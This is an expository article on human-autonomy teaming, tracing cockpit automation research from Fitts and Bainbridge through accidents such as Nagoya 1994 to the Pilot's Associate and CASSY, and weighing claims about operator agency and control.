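# Human-autonomy teaming: its origins in aviation and its claims about operator agency

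## What human-autonomy teaming is and what it claims

Human-autonomy teaming (HAT) is a design approach in which a person and a machine that can make some decisions itself work interdependently towards a shared goal. The machine can be a flight computer, a drone or software. It has its own role and shows the operator what it will do next and why, and authority over a task can pass between the two as conditions change. HAT differs from the more common arrangement, in which the machine works alone and a person watches it for faults. It builds on about four decades of research on how people interact with automation, in cockpits and elsewhere. NASA later drew up design principles for HAT while studying whether one pilot could fly an airliner.

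The two arrangements rest on different ideas of what automation is for. Jay Shively describes both in *Human Autonomy Integration*, his slides for a NASA project on flying drones in civil airspace. Under the "leftover" principle, engineers automate whatever they can, assume that the automation will always work as planned, and give the human the remaining tasks. Under the user-centred approach, they build adjustable automation that the human uses as needed. Shively presents teaming as the way to put the user-centred approach into practice.

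### Automation, autonomy and teams

An automated machine carries out a defined task as programmed, while an autonomous one can choose its own actions in situations its designers did not fully specify. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, add that automation may have some latitude within its task but has no authority over which contexts it operates in, whereas autonomy involves self-governance, adaptation and learning. They compare an autopilot with an autonomous drone that serves as a wingman. A pilot can set an autopilot's heading and altitude and easily check the result, but would hesitate to fly a dangerous mission beside the drone because nobody can verify beforehand what it will do when the mission goes wrong.

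The boundary is soft. Machines are deterministic, so for Lyons and colleagues the distinction "lies in the eye of the human beholder": it depends on how far a person can predict the machine. When prediction fails, the person needs some idea of the machine's goals and reasons. In one experiment that they cite, participants complied twice as often with a route planner's proposal to re-route a drone once they could see why it wanted the change. (Compliance is not the same as good judgement, of course. A convincing reason can accompany a bad route.)

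Lyons and colleagues derive five elements of a human-autonomy team (HAT) from research on human teams. The machine has a high level of agency, it communicates, and its communication conveys its intent. Human and machine share a mental model of the task, of each other's strengths and of who does what. Their work is interdependent. O'Neill, McNeese and colleagues (2022), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, use a shorter definition: people work interdependently towards a common goal with at least one autonomous agent, which fills a distinct role and has a degree of self-government. They found 76 empirical studies that met this definition.

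Other researchers write about much the same thing under other names. "Human-machine teaming" is the loosest. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Autonomy* page quotes the international standard ISO 22989, which defines it as "integration of human interaction with machine intelligence capabilities", a definition that would cover much ordinary software. The editorial *Teamwork in human-machine teaming* uses that label for the review by Lyons and colleagues. In *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023) prefer "human-AI teaming" as an umbrella term for teamwork with any artificially intelligent system that acts at least partly on its own. They object that readers can take the "autonomy" in HAT to mean the human's autonomy, the machine's, or the degree of autonomy in the relationship between them, although it means the machine's. The labels overlap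 enough that findings under one are usually relevant to the others, provided that the machine in the study had some discretion.

### The ten levels of automation

Machines can have more or less discretion, and the best-known measure of how much comes from underwater robotics. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology report, reviewed how people control remote vehicles and manipulators on the seabed with a computer's help. They proposed a scale whose steps, called levels of automation, run from the human doing everything to the machine doing everything. They wanted to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. The table paraphrases the version that later researchers cite most, published by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens in 2000.

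| Level | Division of work for a given decision |
|---|---|
| 1 | The human decides and acts without help |
| 2 | The machine offers a full set of options |
| 3 | The machine narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The machine recommends one option |
| 5 | The machine carries out its recommendation if the human approves |
| 6 | The machine allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | The machine acts, then always informs the human |
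| 8 | The machine acts and informs the human only if asked |
| 9 | The machine acts and informs the human only if it chooses to |
| 10 | The machine decides and acts alone, ignoring the human |

In an invented example, an airliner with fuel for another hour must divert because a storm has closed its destination. At level 2, the flight computer lists every airport within range, with runway lengths and weather. At level 4, it recommends one of them, but the captain still has to enter the new route. At level 5, the computer turns the aircraft after the captain presses a button to approve. At level 6, it announces that it will turn in twenty seconds unless the captain cancels. At level 10, it turns without telling anyone.

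Suppose the captain has overheard on the radio that an aircraft with a burst tyre is blocking the runway at the airport the computer selects, and that the computer has no access to voice radio. At level 4, the captain picks another airport. At level 6, the captain has twenty seconds to notice the computer's announcement, connect it with the radio call and cancel. At level 7, the captain has to reverse a turn that has already begun, and at level 10, the captain cannot use this knowledge to change the decision.

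O'Neill and colleagues use the scale to decide what counts as a team. They treat a machine as an autonomous agent only from level 5 upwards, calling levels 5 and 6 partial autonomy and higher levels high autonomy. This does not quite match the definition used by Lyons and colleagues, under which a computer that follows fixed rules and learns nothing is still automation, even though it could reach level 6.

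Researchers also apply the steps loosely. The experiment *Teammates Instead of Tools* compared four conditions (manual, advice, consent and veto) and matched "veto" to level 7. Its participants could change a decision after the machine had made it, which is a weaker power than stopping it beforehand. The textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction* notes that critics faulted the scale for giving designers no guidance, which the 1978 report was not intended to provide.

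The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) raises a deeper objection in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that putting human control and automation at opposite ends of a single scale makes designers think that more automation must mean less human control. He puts the two on separate axes and cites surgical robots, which are highly automated and give surgeons finer control of an incision. If he is right, a system's level of automation does not determine how much control its operator has.

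### Real control and the feeling of control

In HAT research, "agency" usually refers to the machine. Lyons and colleagues define it as the capability and authority to act when and how the agent desires. Applied to the person, this definition makes operator agency the operator's real power to decide and to change what the system does, which requires capability as well as authority. The captain at level 6 has a formal right to veto the proposal, but has almost no agency if twenty seconds is too short to judge it.

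Sense of agency is the operator's feeling of causing what happens, and it can differ from real control. A captain who chooses freely among three airports may feel fully in charge even though the computer had already removed the best airport from the list. The review *From testbeds to high-stakes work* describes a pursuit game in which implicit guidance from the machine improved people's performance and made them feel more autonomous. A questionnaire about feeling in control therefore cannot show that an operator was in control.

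Few studies measure operator agency or the sense of it. O'Neill's *Future Directions in Human-Autonomy Teams Research* lists what the 76 studies most often assessed: performance in 70 of them, then workload, trust, situation awareness, coordination and shared mental models. The list includes neither. The HAT argument is largely about agency, but HAT experiments have tended to infer it from other measures.

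### How operators lose track and machines fail

Situation awareness means noticing what is happening, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. In the invented diversion, the captain notices that the fuel reading has dropped, understands that the cause is a leak rather than a headwind, and predicts that the plane won't reach the farther airport. A failure at any stage undermines the stages after it.

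An operator is out of the loop when they have lost track of an automated process, which makes them slow to take it over. They can be awake, competent and looking at the right screen but still not know which options the computer evaluated, what it has already changed, or what it is about to do.

A system is brittle if it performs well in the conditions it was designed for and fails abruptly outside them. The diversion computer is brittle when a blocked runway is reported only by radio. Its confidence does not gradually fall as the facts depart from its data, and it recommends the blocked airport as firmly as any other.

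Brittleness and being out of the loop make each other worse. A brittle machine fails in unusual conditions, when an operator who has lost track of the situation has the most to catch up on.

### Three claims

The case for HAT joins three claims that could be true or false separately.

According to the HAT account, operators with too little agency cannot rescue the system when the automation fails. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". On the HAT account, people in these jobs stop following the process because nothing they do depends on it, and they cannot catch up when they have to take over. Shively reports a NASA simulation in which drone pilots responded to air traffic controllers' instructions through one of three interfaces: waypoints only, an autopilot with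 quick inputs, or stick and throttle. Pilots who could only edit waypoints were slower on every component of the response. This result fits the claim, but editing a waypoint may take longer than turning a knob even for a pilot who is following the flight closely.

This claim would be weakened if operators who had only monitored a machine took over after an unexpected failure as quickly and as well as operators who had kept a share of the decisions. Average performance cannot settle the question. O'Neill concludes that higher agent autonomy tends to bring better outcomes, and *From testbeds to high-stakes work* finds that more autonomy is neither uniformly beneficial nor uniformly harmful. If the machines in these studies seldom failed, both findings could hold even if operators took over poorly.

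The second claim is that operators with too much to control become overloaded, so they miss events, act late or make slips. Shively's example is the ground station of the Reaper, a military drone, where the operator needed 22 keystrokes to turn on the autopilot and had to piece the situation together from several screens. The captain in the diversion would face a similar load at level 1, working out fuel and weather for a dozen airports while flying the aircraft and talking to controllers.

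It would count against this claim if operators performed just as well as their manual tasks multiplied, or if supervising a machine took as much attention as doing the work. The second may be true, since Lyons and colleagues point to decades of research in which automation added complexity for the people monitoring it. The Reaper example is also weaker than it looks, because an interface that requires twenty-two keystrokes for one command is badly designed. A better one could reduce the workload without taking any decision away from the operator.

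The third claim is that a fixed division of work fails when conditions change. Shively argues that the best level varies with the mission, with the operator's abilities and present state, and with context such as rain, snow or darkness. Level 4 might suit the diverting captain on a quiet evening. But if smoke fills the cockpit and the captain cannot read the display, nobody can enter the route the computer needs. In adaptive automation the machine changes the division, for instance when a sensor detects signs of high workload. In adaptable automation the operator changes it. The claim does not specify which is better.

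The claim would be weaker if a fixed division of work did as well as a changeable one across such shifts, or if switching itself caused failures because human and machine lost track of who was in charge. Existing human-autonomy teams are not obviously flexible. The review *Team cognition in remote maritime operations* reports that they struggle to reorganise when they face novel challenges and may be rigid in a way that all-human teams are not. *Old Theories, New Teams*, by Nols, Ulfert and Gevers, also finds that they often adapt poorly. These findings show that human-autonomy teams are not necessarily adaptable, but they don't refute the claim, which compares changeable divisions of work with fixed ones rather than with all-human crews.

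Unless researchers specify beforehand how much control is too little or too much for a particular task, the first two claims together can explain any bad outcome but can't predict one. Any crew that fails can be said to have had too little control if it had little, or too much if it had a lot.

### The trade-off

The three claims rest on a trade-off, in which automation that is efficient in routine work may be brittle or may alienate its operators. Lyons and colleagues expect automation to be highly beneficial for simple, repeatable, low-risk tasks, but to lose its benefits or do harm when tasks are complex, fluid and risky.

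Operator alienation is an operator's estrangement from automated work, through lost control, skill, understanding or responsibility. It can occur even when the machine is not brittle. A diversion computer that never made a mistake would still leave the captain with no diversions to practise on and little reason to feel responsible for the choice. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* reports that people often find working with AI less meaningful and motivating than working with another human. This at most suggests alienation, because it doesn't show how the same people would feel about doing the job by hand.

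Shneiderman does not think designers have to accept the trade-off, and he rejects the idea that the computer should be a teammate. He thinks some limits on the operator take away nothing worth keeping. For example, an interlock stops pilots from engaging reverse thrust until a gauge in the landing gear shows that the aircraft is on the ground. In teaming, explaining, asking for approval and handing over authority all take time and attention on the many flights when nothing goes wrong. Whether teaming is worthwhile depends on how often conditions leave the range that the designers planned for, and on how much harm a failed rescue does when they do.

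## Cockpit automation and its critics, 1951–1999

The best-known early attempt to divide work between people and machines came from air traffic control. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts, writing about how to design a better control system, listed what each did better. In the version that Shively reproduces, people were better than the machines of the day at detecting faint lights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and using judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying great force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, holding information briefly and then erasing it, deduction and calculation, and doing many things at once.

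Designers could use Fitts's list to assign each task to the person or the machine, whichever was better at it. Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, points out that sensors and computers now exceed people in many of the abilities at which Fitts judged people superior. Even an up-to-date list would be incomplete, because it compares abilities one task at a time. A pilot who steers by hand also learns how the aircraft is responding. Handing the steering to an autopilot removes that source of knowledge, which a comparison of steering ability doesn't take into account.

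Engineers who follow the "leftover" principle automate what they can and leave the rest to the pilot. They don't compare the abilities of people and machines, or consider whether the remaining tasks suit a person or fit together. In an airliner, those tasks might be typing in the route, talking to controllers, watching for faults and flying by hand when the autopilot disconnects.

### Wiener and Curry's questions

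By 1980, cheap microprocessors let engineers automate almost any cockpit task. In the NASA report *Flight-Deck Automation*, Wiener and Curry (1980) asked which tasks engineers should automate, and suspected that cockpits might already have too much automation. They also saw its benefits. They credited the ground proximity warning system, an alarm that sounds when an aircraft is flying dangerously close to terrain, with a dramatic fall in crashes into terrain after 1974, despite its many false alarms. They also cited an airline for which a 3% saving in fuel could raise profits by 23%.

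Their accident cases show how automation can set off an error or hide one. In March 1979, a small airliner took off from Los Angeles with a device that senses a loss of engine power and turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind. The device was meant to keep the crew from shutting down the wrong engine. A broken hose triggered it on the working right engine, the crew shut down the left one, and the aircraft came down in the Pacific. At Denver in 1976, a false stall warning shook the control column as a DC-9 was about to lift off. Airspeed and nose angle were normal, but the crew abandoned the takeoff and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway.

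The most famous case is the crash of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 near Miami in December 1972. The crew were busy with a landing-gear light that had failed to come on and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged. The aircraft descended slowly into the Everglades on a clear night. Its instruments were working, and the cockpit recorder recorded an altitude alert.

Wiener and Curry chose these accidents as illustrations, and accident reports seldom include propeller devices that worked correctly, so these cases can't show how often automation causes or prevents trouble.

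Much of the report consists of questions for researchers. Do people detect failures better while controlling a system or while watching it? Is there a delay when a passive monitor becomes an active controller? Should the machine change its settings and then inform the pilot, or wait for approval, and should it explain why? How often must pilots practise to keep a manual skill? Wiener and Curry also suspected that moderately reliable equipment might be worse for failure detection than either very unreliable or very reliable equipment. Operators expect an unreliable machine to fail and become good at handling its failures, while a very reliable one rarely fails. A moderately reliable machine works well enough that operators come to trust it, but still fails often enough to surprise them.

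A Boeing 707 had 188 warnings and caution alerts, and a Boeing 747 had 455. Since a single fault could set off many of them, the industry wanted "smart" systems that would rank alarms and suppress obviously false ones. Wiener and Curry asked whether these systems' logic would become too complex for pilots to check, leaving them more reliant on it.

In "Flight-Deck Automation: Promises and Problems" (1980), Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry separated the automation of control, where the pilot monitors the computer, from the automation of monitoring, where the computer monitors the pilot. A designer can increase either without the other. For example, a captain could fly by hand while a computer monitored for a dangerous descent, which a single scale of automation does not describe well. Wiener and Curry predicted that the pilot would always make decisions such as choosing an alternate airport,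 but left open whether the computer should list the options or recommend one.

The evidence on lost skill was thinner. Wiener and Curry knew of no accident in which investigators had cited loss of skill. They relied on accounts from people who trained pilots, including a training manager who described good first officers becoming complacent after eight or nine months on the highly automated L-1011. His airline doubled their en-route training time when they moved to the older Boeing 707. Many pilots already switched the autopilot off regularly, on their own initiative, to keep in practice.

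### Alienation and the bored pilot

Wiener and Curry thought that automation's effect on pilots' attitudes and motivation might prove the most important problem. Sheridan discussed such effects the same year in "Computer Control and Human Alienation", an article for *Technology Review*. Minch and Ray (1986), in *Alienation and Computer User Attitudes*, attribute four observations to the article: computers make people dependent on them, seem magical and hard to understand, distance operators from their jobs, and weaken the belief that hard work leads to success. Looking back in 2014, Sheridan added that users did not quite trust automation, yet sometimes credited it with more knowledge than it had.

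Sheridan's later writings break alienation down further. His undated paper in *Automation* has the longest list of factors, and Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, explains several of them. The table describes each factor in terms of an operator's job.

| Factor | What it means for the operator |
|---|---|
| Separation from the task | The operator acts through a computer, at a distance or after a delay |
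| Unemployment | The machine takes the job or threatens to |
| Erratic mental workload | Demands swing between too little and too much |
| Loss of control | Decisions move from workers to central management |
| Desocialisation | The job involves less contact with other people |
| Deskilling | New duties replace the craft that gave the operator an identity |
| Intimidation | The computer's power makes the operator feel inferior |
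| Technological illiteracy | The operator lacks the knowledge to understand the system |
| Mystification and misplaced trust | The operator cannot tell what the machine will do next, and trusts it wrongly |
| Sense of not being productive | The operator cannot see a personal contribution to the result |
| Abandoned responsibility | The operator stops feeling answerable for what the machine does |
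| Sense of enslavement | The operator feels that the machine is in charge |

Sheridan's list mixes causes, feelings and economic facts, so it probably does not describe a single condition. Minch and Ray offer some indirect evidence. They gave 257 students a questionnaire covering six components of alienation taken from sociology, including powerlessness and meaninglessness. The answers did not separate cleanly into the six components. The clearest division was between feelings about using a computer oneself and feelings about computers in general. Students are not plant operators or pilots, but the result is a reason to study Sheridan's factors one at a time. Deskilling, mystification and abandoned responsibility are the most relevant to safety, since each could make an operator worse at taking over from the automation.

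Zuboff's *Psychological and Organizational Implications of Computer-Mediated Work* (1981) made the bored airline pilot an emblem of the problem. It opens with Thomas Lindstrom, a pilot chosen for his intelligence and stamina whose job is now to watch controls that make all the flight decisions. He is bored and angry at having to "babysit a control panel". Zuboff never says whether Lindstrom is real, and he may well be invented. She bases the paper on fieldwork in several large organisations, but the workplaces she describes in detail are banks, a collections office and a newspaper, and Lindstrom is the only one of her four opening characters she does not quote. His job is also more automated than was usual at the time, since Wiener and Curry had noted a year earlier that pilots still made many of the decisions that computers could have taken over.

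Her evidence from offices is better. A bank installed a system to do routine credit calculations, and six months later none of its twenty analysts had used it. A data analyst who distrusted her computer repeated its calculations by hand, which almost doubled the time a report took. Bill collectors who could not keep up with the accounts on their screens typed in work they had not done, so their managers saw high productivity without the revenue to match. These people were trying to recover some control over their jobs, and their employers got delays and bad data as a result. These cases don't show that pilots would react the same way, since a pilot shares the risk of a crash.

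### Bainbridge's ironies

Alienation matters to passengers partly because a bored operator is unlikely to be able to take over competently. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with examples from aviation.

Bainbridge's argument begins with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and tries to remove them. The designer also makes errors, and these cause operating problems, though Bainbridge concedes that figures on this were hard to interpret and that the people who had them were reluctant to publish. The operator, whom the designer considered too unreliable for routine work, is left with the hardest tasks, those the designer could not work out how to automate, which tend to include abnormal situations.

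Automation also deprives operators of the practice they need for those cases. Experienced plant operators bring a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and correct. This takes timing that deteriorates without use, so a skilled operator who has only watched for months may have lost the skill. After taking over, this operator may make the process oscillate and be unable to tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or a clumsy correction. Something has probably already gone wrong when an operator has to take over, so the task requires more skill than usual.

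Knowledge decays in a similar way. Operators recall what they use often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reports a worry that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Operators also need to know what the process is doing at the moment. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who has to take over from automation in seconds has no time to do this.

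Monitoring, which fills the rest of the operator's time, is also difficult. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies in which even motivated people could not watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. Alarms can detect such events, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. A person also cannot check a computer's decisions in real time when the computer weighs more factors and works faster. If the designer installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate, the operator has no good basis for overruling it and is left with what Bainbridge calls "an impossible task".

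Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Simulators help, but they cannot reproduce unforeseen faults, so training has to teach general strategies. Her other remedies include a short period of manual control in each shift and automatic shutdown wherever stopping is safe and cheap, which is not an option for an aircraft in flight. She also wants automation to fail obviously. Fitts-style lists counted "graceful degradation", or gradual decline under strain, as a human advantage, but when a machine declines gradually, its failure can go unnoticed until it is too late to correct. Wiener and Curry describe a Boeing 707 over the Atlantic whose autopilot disengaged so unobtrusively that the aircraft lost 30,000 feet before it recovered.

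Bainbridge's argument about monitoring is open to a doubt that Wiener and Curry had raised. Most laboratory research on vigilance used simple tasks such as detecting a light, and monitoring a complex system takes more thought. The studies of computer help that Bainbridge reviews also had mixed results. In one, manual control worked better for a single task, but an autopilot worked better in a busy cockpit simulator. In another, pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply in abnormal weather but more deeply when the aircraft had an emergency, perhaps because the autopilot freed them to think.

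Bainbridge's reasoning also leaves open whether automation makes a system less safe overall. The rate of disasters is roughly the rate of emergencies multiplied by the share that operators fail to handle. In an invented example, one flight in 10,000 has an emergency without automation and crews fail in 1% of them, which gives one disaster in a million flights. Automation reduces emergencies to one flight in 100,000, but out-of-practice crews fail in 5% of them, which gives one disaster in two million flights. Flying is then twice as safe, even though crews fail five times as often in an emergency. If they failed in more than 10% of emergencies, automation would make flying less safe. Bainbridge gives good reasons to expect the failure rate to rise, but doesn't estimate by how much.

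### Computerised cockpits and lost modes

Airlines adopted the new equipment anyway. According to FlightGlobal, manufacturers meant cockpit automation to reduce workload, make flight more accurate and let large airliners fly without a flight engineer for the first time. The two remaining pilots increasingly worked through a flight management system, a computer that stores the route and can direct the autopilot along it. Researchers at NASA observed that the system changed the pilots' role in ways nobody had planned.

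One consequence was confusion about modes, the settings that determine which quantity the automation controls. In one mode the autopilot holds a chosen rate of descent, and in another it holds a chosen angle, so the same number on the same dial can produce very different flight paths. In January 1992 an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg descended far too steeply and hit a mountain, killing 87 people. Investigators could not be certain why, but thought the crew had probably intended an angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in vertical-speed mode, where the same setting meant 3,300 feet a minute.

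Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied how pilots lose track of such settings. In an experiment published in 1994, they had airline pilots fly a simulated trip with events chosen to test their understanding of the flight management system. The pilots could make it work in standard situations, but in unusual ones, especially under time pressure, gaps appeared in their understanding of what it would do. In a 1995 article, Sarter and Woods argued that the growing number of modes was only part of the problem. A system could also change mode without a command from the pilot, for instance on reaching a target altitude, so a pilot who remembered every button press could still be wrong about the current mode. When automation behaves in a way its supervisor did not anticipate, the result is usually called an "automation surprise", the term Barshi uses.

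Pilots continued to lose track of automation modes after the 1990s. Sheridan describes the 2013 crash of Asiana flight 214 at San Francisco. The pilot wanted to descend faster but selected an autopilot mode that started a climb, because the aircraft was below the altitude set in the system. The pilot then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle, which put the automatic throttle into a mode that no longer controlled airspeed. Neither the two pilots at the controls nor the observer behind them noticed the change. The aircraft became too slow and struck the sea wall in front of the runway.

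The crew in this accident lost situation awareness in the sense that they could have known exactly where the aircraft was and still been wrong about what it would do next. Better training is one answer, but Sheridan suspects that it has limits, since some systems may have more modes and exceptions than a busy person can keep in mind.

### Billings and the Nagoya crash

Charles Billings, a physician and researcher at NASA Ames, drew principles of human-centred automation from experience with these cockpits and set them out in a 1991 NASA report and a 1997 book. He argued that because pilots are responsible for a safe flight, they must be in command, which requires them to be involved and therefore informed. They must be able to monitor the automation, so it must be predictable. Billings held that the automation must also monitor the pilots, and that each must know the other's intent. *The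 Future Flight Deck* quotes him as wanting "simplicity, clarity and intuitiveness" in automation design. It also favours thrust levers that move when the automation changes power, because pilots can feel the change.

The requirement to know each other's intent anticipates human-autonomy teaming. An accident at Nagoya, Japan, shows what can happen when that knowledge is missing. On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300-600R was approaching the airport with the first officer flying by hand. The following account comes from the 1996 report of Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission.

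At about 1,000 feet the first officer accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which commands the aircraft to abandon the landing and climb. Thrust increased and the aircraft levelled off above its proper path. The captain noticed and told the first officer to disengage the mode, but it remained active. The crew then engaged the autopilot, which began the go-around while the first officer kept pushing the control column forward to descend to the runway.

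The first officer's push on the column moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the tail, to bring the nose down. The autopilot responded by tilting the whole horizontal stabiliser, to which the elevators attach, to bring the nose up. In that mode, pushing on the column did not disconnect the autopilot. For a while the two inputs roughly cancelled out, so the aircraft continued its approach while the stabiliser moved almost to its limit.

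Disconnecting the autopilot did not move the stabiliser back. When the captain took over, he found the column unexpectedly heavy. As the aircraft slowed, its automatic stall protection added thrust, which pushed the nose up further because the engines hang below the wing. The captain then decided to go around after all, which removed the last thing holding the nose down. The aircraft climbed steeply, lost speed, stalled and crashed beside the runway. Of the 271 people on board, 264 died.

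The commission found fault with both the crew and the design. The pilots did not understand the mode they were in or what would happen if they pushed the controls against it, although the manual warned of the danger. No alarm directly indicated that the stabiliser and elevators were far out of balance. After similar incidents, Airbus had issued a modification in 1993 that made the autopilot disconnect when a pilot pushed hard enough on the controls, but the airline had not yet installed it on this aircraft.

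That modification would probably have broken the chain of events. An autopilot that does not yield to the pilot can end up working against the crew, but one that yields too easily can leave nobody flying. In the Everglades crash, investigators thought a pilot had probably bumped the column and released the autopilot's altitude hold without noticing. A clear signal when control changed hands would have helped in both cases. Bainbridge had likewise reported from earlier research that unless people know which tasks the computer is handling, and how, they face the problems of a human team with no clear allocation of responsibility.

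### Limits the pilot can and cannot override

Airbus and Boeing had to decide whether their computers should let a pilot exceed an aircraft's safe limits. Both companies built airliners in which computers pass the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, and both programmed those computers with the flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and forces within which the aircraft can fly safely. The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, has hard limits. In normal operation, its computers prevent the pilot from stalling the aircraft, banking it beyond 67 degrees or exceeding a load of about 2.5 g, two and a half times the force of gravity. The Boeing 777, which entered service in 1995, has soft limits. Its controls become heavier as the aircraft approaches a limit, but a pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough can go past it.

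The case for hard limits is strongest in an emergency with no time for judgement. Suppose a crew come out of cloud and see a hillside ahead. In the Airbus, the pilot can pull the stick all the way back and hold it there, and the computers will get as much lift from the wing as they safely can. In an aircraft without that limit, the pilot has to pull close to the stall without crossing into it, and may pull too little for fear of stalling. Hard limits also guard against overreaction. They remove options that are nearly always mistakes, much like the interlock on reverse thrust that Shneiderman defends.

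Boeing's approach is strongest in situations the designers did not foresee. A pilot may need to risk damaging the aircraft to save it, and nobody can list every such situation in advance. The heavier controls warn the pilot clearly but leave the decision to the person who can see what is happening. Soft limits also offer some protection against faulty data, because a computer that wrongly calculates that the aircraft is near a limit cannot completely block the pilot. Wiener and Curry had anticipated this concern in discussing the Denver takeoff, writing that if a machine had made that choice, it would have been "in the hands of some distant software designer".

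Both camps can cite China Airlines flight 006. In February 1985 this Boeing 747 lost power in one engine over the Pacific. The autopilot compensated for the uneven thrust until it no longer could, which hid the growing problem from the crew, and the aircraft then rolled over and dived about 30,000 feet. The pilots recovered and landed safely, but pulling out of the dive put a load of roughly 5 g on the aircraft, which bent the wings and tore off parts of the tail. A limit of 2.5 g might have prevented that recovery, but a hard limit on bank angle might have stopped the aircraft from rolling over.

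Whether a limit should be hard depends on how often pilots exceed it by mistake, how often they need to exceed it, and how much harm follows in each case. These events are all rare, and accident rates for the two manufacturers do not settle the question because their aircraft also differ in age, routes, training and many other cockpit features. A hard limit reduces the pilot's authority at the edge of the flight envelope, but it may make the pilot more willing to use everything inside it. The authority to exceed the limit is useful only to a pilot who can recognise when to do so, and airline pilots get almost no practice at that.

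## Machine crew members and delegated tasks, 1986–2014

The autopilot at Nagoya kept climbing because it could not detect that the crew was trying to land. In the 1980s, engineers began to build cockpit computers that would infer a crew's intentions from its actions and adjust their help accordingly. They called these systems electronic crew members. Their work led to a long argument over whether the operator or the machine should divide the tasks.

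### The Pilot's Associate and its Army successor

In 1986 the US Air Force and DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, began the Pilot's Associate. It was one of the showcase applications of DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, which had started in 1983. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, the Pilot's Associate was meant to help aircraft commanders with all cockpit decisions. DARPA's managers disagreed about whether such specific projects were a good way to advance computing, but the projects helped the agency win a larger computing budget.

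*Pilot's Associate* (Banks and Lizza, 1991) describes a set of cooperating programs. One assessed the situation outside the aircraft, another assessed the aircraft's own systems, two made plans, and a fifth handled communication with the pilot. A fighter pilot in combat has no time to explain their intentions, so the fifth program had to infer them by comparing the pilot's actions with a library of plans and goals. For example, if a sharp turn off the planned route fitted the goal of evading a missile, the system could display information about the threat. An action that fitted no known plan could be a mistake or a new idea, and the software could not reliably tell which.

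Other researchers treated the problem as one of probability. *Conceptual Design of Goal Understanding Systems* (1988), a technical memorandum for NASA Ames, describes a prototype that estimated how likely each of several competing goals was, given the phase of flight, the pilot's activity and what the radar had found. In an invented example, pilots on the way to a target intend to evade a threat 10% of the time and otherwise to press on. They turn sharply in 80% of the evasive cases and 10% of the others. A sharp turn therefore raises the probability of evasion from 10% to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or 47%. If a radar warning accompanies 90% of evasions and 20% of other cases, and is independent of the turn for a given intention, a turn and a warning together raise the probability to 80%, so a display that rearranged itself for evasion at that point would be wrong 20% of the time.

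The Pilot's Associate ran in simulators and never became an operational crew member. The US Army built on it with the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a five-year, $80 million project for a future attack and scout helicopter. Miller (1999) explains in *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* how the software estimated the crew's intent. It kept a model of every task in the mission and updated it from sensors and from the crew's actions. If soldiers on the ground fired rifles at the helicopter, no sensor would detect the attack, but the system could infer it from the pilot's evasive manoeuvres, weapon movements and radio calls. It would then replace navigation symbols on the map with threat symbols and zoom in. Four small illuminated buttons displayed the system's estimates of the state of the mission and of the most important task for the pilot, the copilot and itself. A pilot who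 disagreed with an estimate could press a button and correct it.

Eight Army pilots, in four crews, tested the associate in Boeing's simulator in early 1998. Each crew flew two full missions with the associate and two with the same advanced sensors and weapons but no associate. The pilots rated their workload at 46 with the associate and 57 without it, on a 100-point scale. They thought it frequently recognised when they were reacting to an enemy, but sometimes switched to its threat displays when they meant to fly on. They also occasionally had to override or correct its displays. None of the pilots turned its functions off, although they all could have.

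Those results are encouraging, but they cover only part of what the term "crew member" suggests. The developers had implemented intent estimation for only one task, reacting to an unexpected enemy. They had designed the system to divide tasks among pilot, copilot and computer, but ran out of time and money before they could include that in the simulation. The pilots therefore tested a machine that rearranged their screens, and the ratings are their opinions. They did not rate their own performance reliably higher with the associate, although on average they judged themselves somewhat more effective at particular missions.

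### CASSY and the European work

American and European researchers discussed the idea at a series of workshops on the "human-electronic crew". The organisers subtitled the first, at Ingolstadt in Germany in 1988, "Can They Work Together?" and a later one, in 1994, "Can We Trust the Team?" By then prototypes existed, and pilots needed to know when to believe them.

One prototype was the Cockpit Assistant System, CASSY, which Reiner Onken's group at the German armed forces university in Munich developed for civil flights. CASSY compared the crew's actions with a model of what they should be doing at each stage of a flight under instrument rules. When the two differed, the software classified the difference as either an error or a deliberate change of plan. It warned the crew about errors, and updated the flight plan to match changes it classified as deliberate. This was easier than inferring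 a fighter pilot's intentions, because civil crews follow standard procedures most of the time.

Onken wanted the assistant to direct the crew's attention to the most urgent task, and to take work off them only if they were still overloaded. *The Cognitive Cockpit Assistant Systems CASSY/CAMA* (Onken, 1999) reports extensive simulator tests and successful flights on ATTAS, a research aircraft of the German aerospace centre, DLR. The flights showed that the software could keep up with a crew outside the laboratory. To find out whether the assistant made flying safer, researchers would have needed comparable flights without it, and enough flights for some serious errors to occur.

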